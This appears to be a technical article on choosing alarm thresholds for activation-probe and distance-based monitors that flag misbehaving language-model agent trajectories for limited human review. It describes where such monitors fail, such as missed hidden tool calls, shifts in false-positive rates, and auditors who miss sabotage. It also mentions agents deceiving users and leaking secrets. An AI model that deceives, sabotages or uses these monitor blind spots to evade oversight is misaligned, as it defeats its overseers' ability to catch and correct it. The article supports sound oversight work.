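# Setting alarm thresholds for activation-based misbehaviour detectors when human review is limited

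## How hidden states become alarms for human reviewers

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task on its own by calling tools such as a browser or a mailbox, reading the results and choosing the next step. The complete record of one run is called a trajectory. Companies that operate many agents want to know when one of them deceives its user or obeys instructions that an attacker planted in a web page, but they cannot have people read everything. Monitors are automatic checks that select a small share of the records for human review.

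An activation detector condenses the numbers a model computes internally while processing text into one suspicion score. A higher score means the model's activity looks less like normal behaviour or more like known misbehaviour. A cutoff (or threshold) on the score determines which trajectories reviewers see. Choosing the cutoff is separate from building the score, and a detector with a good score can still have a useless cutoff.

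### Hidden states

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a hidden state, a vector of *d* numbers, called activations, that the model uses to represent that token in its context. In Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers, *d* is 8,192.

Many detectors read a single layer. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) looked for conversations in which a model's answer could do serious harm, and chose layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B by cross-validation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, which used a layer from the middle of the model. The model computes its hidden states anyway, so reading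 them takes very little extra computation. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that it takes about six orders of magnitude less computation than using a separate language model as a monitor.

A long trajectory yields thousands of vectors, but the review queue needs one number per trajectory, so the detector has to pool. It can average over tokens, take the highest-scoring token, use only the last token, or take the highest average over a sliding window. None of these is best for every task. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, the designs that drew on every token did best, probably because whether a conversation is high-stakes depends on all of it. Kramár and colleagues needed to detect a harmful passage somewhere in a very long prompt, where averaging dilutes the signal. One of their designs keeps only the highest-scoring tokens.

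### Distance from normal

One family of detectors measures how far a hidden state lies from the normal ones. Take *n* hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_n$ from ordinary, harmless work and compute their mean $\mu$, which serves as the prototype of normal behaviour. The simplest suspicion score is the Euclidean distance to it:

$$S_E(h) = \lVert h-\mu\rVert = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j (h_j-\mu_j)^2}$$

This treats all directions alike, and hidden states do not vary equally in all directions. Suppose normal work spreads one coordinate with a standard deviation of 10 and another with a standard deviation of 0.1. A shift of 5 in the first is unremarkable. A shift of 5 in the second is fifty standard deviations, yet the Euclidean distance counts the two the same. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this with the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the normal hidden states, which records how much each coordinate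 varies and how the coordinates vary together:

$$S_M(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)}$$

If $\Sigma$ is diagonal, the formula divides each coordinate's deviation by its standard deviation before summing the squares. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) applies this version to the change in hidden state from each layer to the next. A full $\Sigma$ is harder to estimate. At *d* = 8,192 it has about 33.6 million free entries, and with fewer samples than dimensions the estimated matrix has no inverse. *TrajGuard* (2026), a detector for jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safety training), projects the hidden states into a smaller space and then applies shrinkage, which pulls the estimated covariance towards a simpler, more stable matrix.

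The main attraction of a distance score is that $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ require no examples of misbehaviour, so the score can't be biased towards a fixed set of them. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) argue in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* that new attacks and new kinds of harm keep appearing, and that a classifier trained on a fixed set of unsafe examples may generalise poorly beyond them.

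The drawback is that unusual conversations can be harmless. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a guard model, a language model fine-tuned to label conversations safe or unsafe, on seven kinds of failure deliberately kept out of its training data. They set the cutoff so that 1% of ordinary safe conversations exceeded it. The guard model alone flagged 38.8% of the unseen failures on average, and adding a Mahalanobis distance to its score raised that to 44.8%. But the combined monitor also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili, while the guard model alone flagged none. Once this problem had been noticed, adding just twenty Swahili samples to the normal data reduced the figure to 7.6% and left the detection rate unchanged.

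### Trained probes

The other family learns from labelled examples of both kinds. A linear probe is a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$, with score

$$S_P(h) = \sigma(w^{\top}h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss, $-\sum_i [\,y_i \log S_P(h_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-S_P(h_i))\,]$, where $y_i$ is 1 for a misbehaving example and 0 for a normal one. The loss is large when the probe confidently assigns an example to the wrong class. In effect, training finds the direction in hidden-state space that best separates the two classes, and the score measures how far along that direction a new hidden state lies.

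Getting labels is the hard part because real misbehaviour is scarce. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o write their training conversations. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of agents that deceive users under pressure, found so few real cases of concealment and equivocation that it generated synthetic dialogues to fill the gap.

Supervised training also doesn't guarantee that a detector will catch failures outside its training set. Feng and colleagues' guard model is a much larger classifier than a linear probe, but it also learned from labels. At the 1% cutoff, it flagged 2.8% of the conversations in which an assistant hid its tool calls and 0.0% of those with insecure code. The combined monitor, which adds the Mahalanobis distance, flagged only 8.5% and 1.8%.

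### Flags and error rates

Write $S$ for the suspicion score and $t$ for the cutoff. A unit with $S > t$ is a flag, and it goes to review. (Here the unit is a trajectory; it could also be a conversation or a single turn.) Two rates describe what a given cutoff does:

- The false-positive rate is the share of normal units that the detector flags, $\mathrm{FPR}(t) = \Pr(S>t \mid \text{normal})$.
- The detection rate, also known as the true-positive rate or recall, is the share of misbehaving units that it flags, $\mathrm{TPR}(t) = \Pr(S>t \mid \text{misbehaving})$.

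Raising the threshold $t$ can lower the detection rate and the false-alarm rate but never raise them, so the same detector can have very different operating points depending on $t$. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tests its probes at three thresholds: the default score of 0.5, the score that 1% of normal tool outputs exceed in the applications used for training, and the score that 1% exceed in the application under test. Kramár and colleagues instead choose the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of errors on validation data, giving false alarms the most weight.

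The number that most often sums up a detector is the AUROC, the area under the receiver-operating-characteristic curve. The curve plots TPR against FPR as $t$ sweeps from high to low. The area has a simpler reading, which Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes out: draw one misbehaving unit with score $S^+$ and one normal unit with score $S^-$ at random, and

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac12 \Pr(S^+ = S^-)$$

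Labels improve a detector's ranking when they are available. Chen and colleagues compared detectors across six models, on a scale where chance scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A supervised linear probe scored between 0.97 and 0.99, and the Mahalanobis distance scored between 0.76 and 0.91.

That formula does not contain $t$, so the AUROC cannot be used to choose a cutoff. A detector can also have a high AUROC and still be useless at every cutoff that produces few enough alarms for reviewers to handle. Suppose 2% of normal trajectories score above every misbehaving one, and the other 98% score below. The AUROC is 0.98, but a cutoff with a 1% false-positive rate falls inside that top 2% and detects no misbehaviour.

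Real detectors can have a high AUROC and still miss most positive cases at a low false-positive rate. *AgentDecept*'s probe for falsification, meaning false claims in an agent's report, had an AUROC of 0.979 on trajectories from Google's Gemini models. It detected 7 of the 37 deceptive trajectories (18.9%) at a 1% false-positive rate, 21 (56.8%) at 2%, and all 37 at 5%. With so few deceptive trajectories, the exact percentages deserve little weight. The false-positive rates are also per neutral turn, while the detection rates are per trajectory. A trajectory can run to 60 turns, so the false-alarm rate per trajectory could be much higher than 5%. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe, with a mean AUROC of about 0.92, detected 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false-positive rate. In Gao's most extreme case, a probe had an AUROC of 0.922 on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks planted in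 the data that an agent's tools return, but detected none of the 38 positive cases at a cutoff meant to allow 5% false alarms.

A higher AUROC also does not always mean better detection at the cutoff in use. Gao retrained a probe that predicts refusals, concentrating the training on the range where false alarms are few. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the cutoff for a 10% budget rose from 77.8% to 81.1%. Gao labels this result exploratory because he had already seen the test results, and a version aimed at a 5% budget made detection worse.

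### What reviewers actually open

Reviewers never observe a false-positive rate. They open flags, and what matters to them is precision, the share of flags that are real misbehaviour. Precision depends on both error rates and on the base rate $\pi$, the share of all units in which misbehaviour occurs:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}$$

Take a company whose agents complete 100,000 trajectories a day, 10 of which involve misbehaviour. The detector has a false-positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 80%, which would be a strong result by the standard of the tests above. On an average day:

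| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaving | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Normal | about 1,000 | about 98,990 | 99,990 |
| Total | about 1,008 | about 98,992 | 100,000 |

Precision is 8 in 1,008, or about 0.8%, so a reviewer opens about 126 flags for each real case. The flagged trajectories still contain about 80 times as many real cases as 1,008 picked at random, which would contain 0.1 on average. But at this cutoff the detector is of little use to a team that can read 50 trajectories a day.

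The problem is often hard to see in test sets. McKenzie and colleagues made half the conversations in theirs high-stakes, which is a sensible way to compare detectors. On such a set, the detector in the example would have a precision of 98.8% with the same two error rates.

### Two meanings of calibration

Researchers use "calibration" in two senses. Calibrating a cutoff means finding the $t$ that produces a chosen error rate, for instance the score that only 1% of normal trajectories exceed. Calibrating probabilities means adjusting the scores to match observed frequencies, so that 70% of all units with a score of 0.7 are misbehaving. Probability calibration is usually measured by expected calibration error, which *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) describes as the gap between predicted probability and observed frequency across bins of predictions.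 The paper also describes Platt scaling, a common correction that fits a small logistic regression to the raw outputs.

Probe scores are mostly not true probabilities, even though $\sigma$ puts them between 0 and 1. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes that separate correct medical statements from incorrect ones. The probes ranked the statements well, but their mean calibration error was 0.341. Platt scaling cut that to 0.135, but 15 of the 16 combinations of model and writing style stayed above 0.05, the conventional bar for good calibration. Some of the distortion comes from training. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a study of internal signals for checking a model's reasoning, gave extra weight to the rarer class during training, which shifts the whole scale of the outputs.

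A change in base rate also makes a probe's probabilities wrong. If a probe is perfectly calibrated on data where half the units are misbehaving, a score of 0.7 means a 70% probability of misbehaviour. In traffic where one unit in 10,000 is misbehaving, and the scores within each class are distributed as before, the same score means a probability of about 0.02%.

Setting a cutoff by its error rate requires only a ranking and a sample of normal scores, not probabilities. If $g$ is any strictly increasing function, then $S > t$ exactly when $g(S) > g(t)$, so rescaling the scores and the cutoff together doesn't change which cases are flagged. However, a fixed cutoff such as 0.5 can't be reused across settings on the assumption that it represents the same risk in each. In the medical study, the cutoff that gave the largest difference between detection rate and false-positive rate ranged from 0.04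 to 1.00 across writing styles for one model.

### Three questions about any cutoff

A cutoff is set from a finite sample of normal work, so its true false-positive rate is uncertain. If none of 100 fresh normal trajectories exceeds the cutoff, the true rate could still be nearly 3% at the usual 95% confidence level, or about 3,000 false flags a day in the example above. Conformal methods, which rank new scores against held-out normal ones, can guarantee limits on the false-positive rate under stated assumptions.

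A detector with a certified false-alarm rate of 1% might catch 80% of misbehaviour or none of it. Gao points out that more normal data can make the certified rate more precise without better separating the scores for normal behaviour from those for misbehaviour.

A detector's false-positive rate can change in deployment. In Feng and colleagues' work, it rose from 1% to 98.4% when the language changed. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that ordinary model updates also shifted the false-positive rate at a frozen cutoff, while the AUROC hardly moved. A team that tracked only the AUROC would have missed most of the failures.

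## Turning reviewer capacity into a permitted false-alarm rate

In the example of a company that runs 100,000 trajectories a day, a cutoff with a 1% false-positive rate gave reviewers about 1,000 false flags a day. That rate was set without considering reviewer capacity. A team can instead use the hours its reviewers have available to calculate the highest false-positive rate they can handle.

### From reviewer hours to a rate

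Suppose five reviewers each spend six hours a day on audits, and a proper audit takes 15 minutes. In those 30 hours, they can complete 120 audits. The team reserves 20 for random trajectories that the detector did not flag, which leaves a review budget of $B = 100$ flags a day.

If the detector misses two misbehaving trajectories a day among roughly 99,900 unflagged ones, those 20 random daily checks will find one about once in seven years. They can catch a larger failure, such as a common kind of misbehaviour that the detector misses entirely. If 30 days of checks, covering 600 trajectories, find no misbehaviour, we can say with 95% confidence that it makes up less than about 0.5% of the unflagged work, assuming the reviewers would have recognised it.

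For $N$ units a day and a base rate $\pi$, the expected number of flags is

$$F = N\,[(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR} + \pi\,\mathrm{TPR}]$$

The first term counts false flags and the second counts real ones. Requiring $F \le B$ and solving for the false-positive rate gives the limit:

$$\mathrm{FPR} \le \frac{B/N - \pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{1-\pi}$$

With 10 misbehaving trajectories a day and a detection rate of 80%, the permitted false-alarm rate is 0.092%. The 80% is optimistic because it is the detection rate at the looser 1% cutoff, and a stricter cutoff can only lower it. But the detection rate hardly affects the limit, which would be 0.100% for a detector that caught nothing and 0.090% for one that caught everything. About 0.1% is therefore a fair first answer, a tenth of the rate in the original example.

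The detection rate starts to matter when misbehaviour is common. With 100 cases a day and 80% detection, real cases take up 80 of the 100 daily review slots, so the permitted false-alarm rate falls to 0.02%. If the team kept the rate at 0.1%, it would face about 180 flags a day.

One way to avoid this dependence is to budget only for false alarms. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, maximise detection while limiting the share of harmless trajectories that a monitor flags. Setting that limit requires no estimate of the base rate, though reviewers must still check the correct flags. Their experiments allow a false-positive rate of up to 10%, which would mean up to 10,000 false flags a day at the example company. Their benchmark, with about 6,200 transcripts, is too small to test a limit of 0.1% reliably, because that limit would allow only about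 six false flags even if every transcript were harmless.

A detector may also be unable to hit the limit exactly. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026), a study of detectors for industrial plants, notes that the false-positive rate jumps each time the cutoff crosses another normal sample's score. The jumps are tiny when all scores differ. But if 0.5% of normal trajectories share the highest possible score, the cutoff flags either all 500 of them or none. Such ties are a risk with language-model monitors that answer on a scale of 1 to 10. They can also occur with a probe if the software rounds its output to 1.0. In that case, the team should rank trajectories by the raw value $w^{\top}h+b$ instead.

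### Leaving slack for busy days

If reviewers can check 100 flags a day, a threshold that produces 100 a day on average will often overload them. When trajectories raise flags independently, each with a small probability, the daily count approximately follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The standard deviation is therefore 10, and the count exceeds 100 on about 47% of days. Reviewers must then hurry, skip flags or leave some for the next day. If they leave some, the backlog tends to grow, because every busy day adds to the queue and reviewers can't use spare time on quiet days once the queue is empty. Starting from an empty queue, the average backlog reaches roughly 120 flags after 250 days.

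The team therefore has to aim for an average below 100 flags a day. With a mean of 84, about 96% of days stay at or below 100 flags (a mean of about 85 would give 95%). If eight of the 84 are real cases, the permitted false-positive rate drops from 0.092% to about 0.076%.

A team that can let flags wait needs less spare review capacity. If flags average 93 a day, 95% of five-day periods stay within the five-day budget of 500. But waiting is risky because, as Pramod and colleagues point out, nobody can recall data that an agent has already sent out.

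Traffic also varies. On a day with 30% more trajectories, the expected number of flags rises from 84 to 109, so $N$ should reflect traffic on a busy day. If the agents work seven days a week and the reviewers five, the week's 500 audits must cover seven days of flags, which allows about 71 a day before leaving any slack.

The Poisson calculation also assumes that flags are unrelated, and often they aren't. A scheduled job might run the same odd prompt several hundred times overnight, or a new customer might write in a language missing from the normal data. Feng and colleagues' combined monitor flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations in one such language, Swahili. At that rate, 500 such conversations would use up almost five days of the review budget.

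Suppose flags come in related groups of ten, and the groups arrive independently. The variance of the daily count is then ten times its mean. With an average of 84 flags, the count exceeds 100 on about 23% of days, and the average has to fall to about 62 to reduce that to 5%. A team with good records can instead apply a candidate cutoff to several months of past traffic and count the days when flags exceed review capacity.

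Keeping spare audit capacity for bursts of flags is inefficient, because some audits then go unused on most days. Showing reviewers a group of near-identical flags as one item may be more efficient.

### What counts as one alarm

To convert a false-positive rate into a number of false alarms, the team needs to know how often the detector makes a decision. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, a detector decides every 30 seconds, or about 2,880 times a day. At a 1% rate, it would raise about 29 false alarms a day, and at 0.1%, about three. A detector with the same 1% rate that decided once an hour would raise one false alarm about every four days.

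With agents, it is easy to set the false-positive rate per reading by mistake when the review budget is per task. A detector might score every step of a 20-step trajectory, while the reviewer opens the whole trajectory as one item. The company's 100,000 daily trajectories would produce two million readings. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% per reading, the detector would flag about 1,980 trajectories a day if the readings were independent, nearly twenty times the budget.

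Gao sets out the general relation. If each of $n$ independent readings on a normal task has a false-positive rate $p$, the chance that none of them raises an alarm is $(1-p)^n$, and the task's false-positive rate is

$$R_0 = 1-(1-p)^n$$

Readings from the same task are seldom independent. Without any assumption about how they depend on one another, all that follows is

$$p \le R_0 \le \min(1,\,np)$$

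The lower limit applies when all the readings on a task raise alarms together or not at all. The upper limit applies when alarms never coincide, so that each one falls on a different task for as long as there are tasks left. For a rate of 5% per reading, the range quickly becomes wide:

| Readings per task | Lowest possible task rate | Task rate if independent | Highest possible task rate |
|---|---|---|---|
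| 1 | 5% | 5.0% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 22.6% | 25% |
| 10 | 5% | 40.1% | 50% |
| 20 | 5% | 64.2% | 100% |

The longest *AgentDecept* trajectories run to 60 turns. If turns were independent, a false-alarm rate of 1% per turn would give such a trajectory about a 45% chance of at least one false alarm, and a rate of 5% would give it about a 95% chance.

Real readings fall between the limits. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, had one agent press a second agent for up to 20 rounds to reveal a secret, such as a deploy token, that the second agent's operator had told it never to share. Before each model call, a linear probe read the second agent's hidden state and predicted whether the call would leak the secret. Raghav set the cutoff so that 5% of calls exceeded it in control episodes, where the first agent never asked for the secret. If flags had been independent across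 calls, about 69% of these episodes would have had at least one. The actual figure was 59%, because flags clustered within episodes.

The probe did well on individual calls from Qwen3-32B, an open model. It caught 82% of the leaking calls in the test episodes, and about 24% of the calls it flagged were real leaks, compared with about 2% of all calls. But Raghav also found that halting an episode at any alarm would stop most harmless episodes.

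The repair is to calibrate on whole tasks. For a task with step scores $S_1, \dots, S_n$, define

$$Z = \max(S_1, \dots, S_n)$$

At least one step's score exceeds $t$ exactly when $Z$ does. So the team runs the detector over every step of a set of normal tasks, keeps the highest score from each task, and sets $t$ so that the permitted share of these maxima exceeds it. With 10,000 normal tasks and a limit of 0.1%, ten maxima may exceed $t$. The team doesn't need to assume anything about the dependence between steps, because the maxima already reflect it. The detector can raise the alarm at the first step whose score exceeds $t$, without waiting for the task to end.

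Gao stresses that repeated readings from the same task are not independent samples, so twenty of them count as only one calibration example. This matters because a strict limit on false alarms requires many examples.

If a team has only a per-reading rate to work with, it can invert the formula for independent readings. For a task rate of $\alpha$ over $n$ readings,

$$p = 1-(1-\alpha)^{1/n} \approx \frac{\alpha}{n}$$

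A limit of 0.1% on a 20-step task requires a rate of about 0.005% per reading, or one normal reading in 20,000. Setting the per-reading rate to exactly $\alpha/n$ keeps the task rate at or below $\alpha$ however the readings depend on each other, but it can leave most of the review capacity unused. If a task's readings all raise alarms together, the task rate is only 0.005%, and reviewers receive five false flags a day when they could have handled about a hundred. Setting the threshold from the task maxima avoids this problem.

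Tasks also differ in length, and longer tasks have more chances to produce a high score. If each reading independently has a 0.005% chance of a false alarm, a 200-step task has about a 1% chance of being falsely flagged, ten times that of a 20-step task. Calibrating on the maximum score from each task in a representative mix gives the right average rate, but most false flags may still come from one kind of long task. Gao distinguishes this average limit from a limit on the worst group, and suggests that a deployment could require every group to stay below $\alpha$ or give each group its own budget. Separate limits require enough normal tasks in every group, and several groups in Gao's tests had too few.

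The right unit is sometimes larger than a single task. If a system automatically retries failed work, a reviewer may want to see all the attempts together. Gao's AgentDojo test, for example, treated ten attempts at a case as one unit. When attempts are grouped this way, each calibration maximum should also be taken over the whole group.

### How long a careful review takes

The budget depends heavily on the assumption that each flag takes 15 minutes to review. At 30 minutes per audit, the five reviewers complete 60 audits, which leaves 40 for flags after the 20 random checks. At 90 minutes they complete 20, so the random checks leave no time for flags. Even 90 minutes may be too little to catch subtle misbehaviour. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) report that people who audited records of AI research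 for 90 minutes did not distinguish sabotaged from honest work significantly better than chance.

Real cases usually take longer than false ones, because somebody has to find out what the agent did and repair the damage. It is therefore safer to budget in minutes than in flags. If a false flag takes $L_0$ minutes, a real one takes $L_1$, and $C$ minutes remain after the random checks, the constraint becomes

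$$N\,[(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}\,L_0 + \pi\,\mathrm{TPR}\,L_1] \le C$$

Suppose each of the eight real cases takes two hours to review. Together they take 16 of the team's 30 hours, and the random checks take five. The remaining nine hours are enough to review 36 false flags, so the permitted false-alarm rate is about 0.036%, well under half the first estimate. Reserving any time as slack would lower it further.

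Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, proposes a similar constraint for institutions such as patent offices, which must review a growing volume of AI-written submissions. The number of items multiplied by the time per item must not exceed effective reviewer time, which fatigue or overload can reduce below its nominal maximum. Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis and doesn't measure how much fatigue reduces reviewer time. As a hypothetical example, if reviewers work at half speed for the last two of their six hours, the team has 25 effective hours instead of 30. That is enough for 100 audits, which leaves 80 for flagged items after the random checks.

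Some evidence on hurried review comes from patent examiners, who can have less time for each application after a promotion. Naito cites research in which such promotions led examiners to search less and grant more patents, with lower average validity. Patent applications are very different from agent trajectories, but the finding is a reason to doubt that a team can double its budget by halving the time per flag, because reviewers may miss more of the real cases they audit.

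Reviewers also become less careful when real misbehaviour is rare. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes how employees review commands that its coding agent asks to run. This review seems weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the request. The company thinks the likely reason is that nearly all such reviews turn up nothing malicious, so users stop being cautious. Dedicated auditors may do better, since these employees are interrupted in their own work. But even at the 0.092% limit, 92 of every 100 flags in the example are false, and a reviewer who has closed forty false flags in a row probably reads the next one less closely.

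A team can measure the effect by slipping staged cases of misbehaviour into the queue and counting how many its reviewers report. Staged cases take up places in the queue, but without them the team has little idea whether 15 minutes is enough.

### Cutoffs based on costs

A fixed limit takes the number of reviewers as given. A cost-based cutoff is the one at which opening another flag stops being worth the money. Let $c$ be the cost of one review, $H$ the harm that a reviewer prevents by recognising a real case, and $r$ the probability that the reviewer recognises it. If a unit with a given score has probability $q$ of being misbehaviour, opening it costs $c$ and prevents an expected $q\,r\,H$ of harm. The team should open it when

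$$q > \frac{c}{rH}$$

Suppose a review costs \$20, the average missed case costs \$10,000 and reviewers recognise half of the real cases they open. Reviewing a flag is then worthwhile if the chance that it is real exceeds 1 in 250. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a trajectory reaches that probability when its score is about 40 times as common among misbehaving trajectories as among normal ones. If a missed case costs \$100,000 instead, the score needs to be only about four times as common.

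The number of flags from this calculation can be above or below 100. If it is 30, filling the remaining review places wastes money. If it is 3,000, the company needs more reviewers or a better detector.

A cost-based cutoff is harder to set than a fixed limit because it needs more inputs. A fixed limit requires the daily volume, the reviewers' capacity, a sample of normal scores and a rough ceiling on how common misbehaviour is. A cost-based cutoff also requires the base rate, the distribution of scores among misbehaving units, the reviewers' success rate and a price for missed harm. The first two are hard to estimate because real examples are scarce. A probe's output can't be used as $q$, since it is seldom a true probability. Nobody has a reliable price for the harm done when an agent quietly deceives its user. Changing that price from \$10,000 to \$100,000 moved the required ratio from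 40 to 4, and a tenfold error in the base rate would change it just as much.

Gao writes down both versions. One maximises detection subject to a false-alarm limit. The other maximises

$$b\,R_1(t) - c\,R_0(t) - C_{\mathrm{monitor}}(t)$$

where $R_1$ and $R_0$ are the alarm rates for unsafe and safe attempts, $b$ is the benefit attached to the first, $c$ is the cost attached to the second and $C_{\mathrm{monitor}}$ is the cost of running the monitor. Since both rates are conditional on the kind of attempt, $b$ and $c$ have to include how common each kind is. Gao didn't measure the costs and used the fixed limit. Kramár and colleagues' weighted sum of errors also belongs to the cost-based family, with chosen weights in place of measured costs.

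A false alarm also does more harm if it halts a running agent, because it may spoil a harmless task as well as take a reviewer's time. Reading a completed trajectory takes only the reviewer's time. A team that does both probably needs two cutoffs, with the stricter one for halting.

The fixed limit is more practical for daily operation because a team can obtain its inputs. The cost calculation is better for deciding how many reviewers to employ. Suppose that, at a budget of 100 flags, one in 1,000 of the lowest-scoring flags is real. With the same \$20 review and 50% recognition rate, stopping at 100 flags makes sense only if a missed case costs less than \$40,000, so a company that estimates the harm at \$1 million should hire more reviewers.

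### Review volumes that laboratories have published

Anthropic's February report gives figures for its internal use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A language model supervised at least 10% of code edits and shell commands for more than 90% of employees and flagged on the order of 10,000 cases a week. A second model removed common kinds of false positives and summarised what remained. A researcher then read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

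At 15 minutes each, the 10,000 flags would take 2,500 hours a week to review, the full reviewing time of about 83 people on the six-hour schedule above. The 20 transcripts would take five hours. The supervisor caught 91% of 187 synthetic attacks in an early test, but Anthropic had not tested the filter that came after it, so the share of attacks that would have reached the researcher is unknown.

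These figures are already dated. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August 2026, describes expanding this monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's account of the company's second risk report, says that about 50 trajectories a week reach manual review. If the example company read only 50 a week, it could flag about 0.007% of its 700,000 weekly trajectories.

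Sampling is another way to keep the number of flags down. According to the same blog post, one monitor covered 25% of the consequential tool calls from common coding agents but only 0.2% of other internal traffic involving tools. The incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating for misalignment risk all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. Traffic is sampled because language-model monitors are expensive to run. An activation detector costs so little to run that it should usually score everything. Scoring half the trajectories with a 0.2% false-positive rate produces as many false flags as scoring all of them with a 0.1% rate, but misses every case in the unscored half. Scoring all of them catches at least as much misbehaviour as long as each loosening of the cutoff adds less detection than the one before, as is usual.

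Searching old records produces far more flags to review. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the first pass of one such search flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 1.9%, for closer review. At 15 minutes each, people would need 2.3 million hours to read them. Anthropic used its own models and interpretability tools to work out what had happened.

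All of these volumes depend at least partly on monitors that read text, so they indicate how much human review a large laboratory does rather than how many flags an activation detector would raise. No laboratory appears to have published how many agents it runs, which outsiders would need to convert 20 or 50 reviews a week into a false-positive rate. Laboratories also don't appear to have published how long their reviewers spend on each flag, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers had time to read each case properly.

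## Setting the cutoff from held-out normal data

The example company can allow a false-positive rate of about 0.076%. To find the cutoff that gives this rate, it needs suspicion scores from tasks that it knows are normal and did not use to build the detector.

### The basic procedure

1. Divide the normal tasks at random into a fitting set and a calibration set.
2. Build the detector on the fitting set. This includes choosing the layer and the pooling rule, and computing $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ or training a probe.
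3. Freeze the detector.
4. Score every task in the calibration set, keeping the highest score from each task.
5. Sort these $n$ scores and take the $k$-th highest as the cutoff, where $k$ is $\alpha(n+1)$ rounded down and $\alpha$ is the permitted rate.

If new normal tasks resemble the old ones, a new task's score is equally likely to fall in any of the $n+1$ positions among the sorted calibration scores. It therefore exceeds the $k$-th highest with average probability $k/(n+1)$, which is at most $\alpha$.

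With 10,000 calibration tasks, $\alpha(n+1)$ is 7.6, so the company uses the seventh-highest score ($k = 7$) and expects about 70 false flags a day. That figure is an average over possible calibration sets. The true rate varies from set to set with a standard deviation of roughly $\sqrt{k}/n$, or about 26 flags a day.

| Calibration tasks | Cutoff | Expected false flags a day | Standard deviation |
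|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | highest score (breaks the limit) | about 500 | about 500 |
| 2,000 | highest score | 50 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 7th-highest score | 70 | 26 |
| 100,000 | 76th-highest score | 76 | 9 |

A team can set a cutoff from held-out normal data for a detector that is already running. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) describes software that calibrates a fitted detector on a separate set of normal data without changing the detector.

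### Why examples used in fitting score too low

Using the same normal data to fit the detector and set the cutoff is a problem because each example in the fitting set pulls the mean towards itself and stretches the covariance in its own direction. It therefore looks more normal than an equally unusual new example would.

For the full Mahalanobis distance, we can calculate the size of this bias. With $n$ examples and $d$ features, the average squared distance of the fitted examples is always $d(n-1)/n$. If the data are normally distributed, the average for a new example is

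$$\frac{d\,(n^2-1)}{n\,(n-d-2)}$$

With 200 examples and 32 features, these averages are 31.8 and 38.6. If a team sets its cutoff at the 90th percentile of the fitted examples' scores, expecting 10% false alarms, it will flag about 36% of new normal examples. The bias almost disappears with 20,000 examples but grows quickly as the number of features approaches the number of examples.

Trained probes have the same problem, because training lowers the scores of the normal examples it uses. A linear probe on 8,192 activations can almost always separate 8,000 training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. The training scores then can't be used to predict how new normal tasks will score.

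Preparing the data can also leak information from the calibration set. Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, studied steps such as rescaling features or keeping those with the highest variance, which many researchers consider safe to run on a whole dataset because they don't use the labels. In their regression experiments, running these steps before setting aside the validation data could make the measured error too high or too low, sometimes by a lot. Of 20 papers in *Science* that used cross-validated prediction, seven had preprocessed all their data before splitting it.

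For a distance score, centring and rescaling on all the data usually make the calibration scores too low, so the cutoff is too low and there are too many false alarms. Moscovich and Rosset recommend learning every such step from the training data and applying it unchanged to the validation data. For an activation detector, this applies to centring, rescaling and any projection into a smaller space.

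### Reusing examples when there are few

When normal data are scarce, the team can use cross-validation to avoid the waste of a single split. They divide the examples into, say, ten parts, fit the detector on nine and score the tenth, and repeat until every example has been scored by a detector that wasn't fitted on it. Leave-one-out cross-validation uses as many parts as there are examples. With a distance detector, refitting takes little compute because the team can store the hidden states and recompute only $\mu$ and $\Sigma$.

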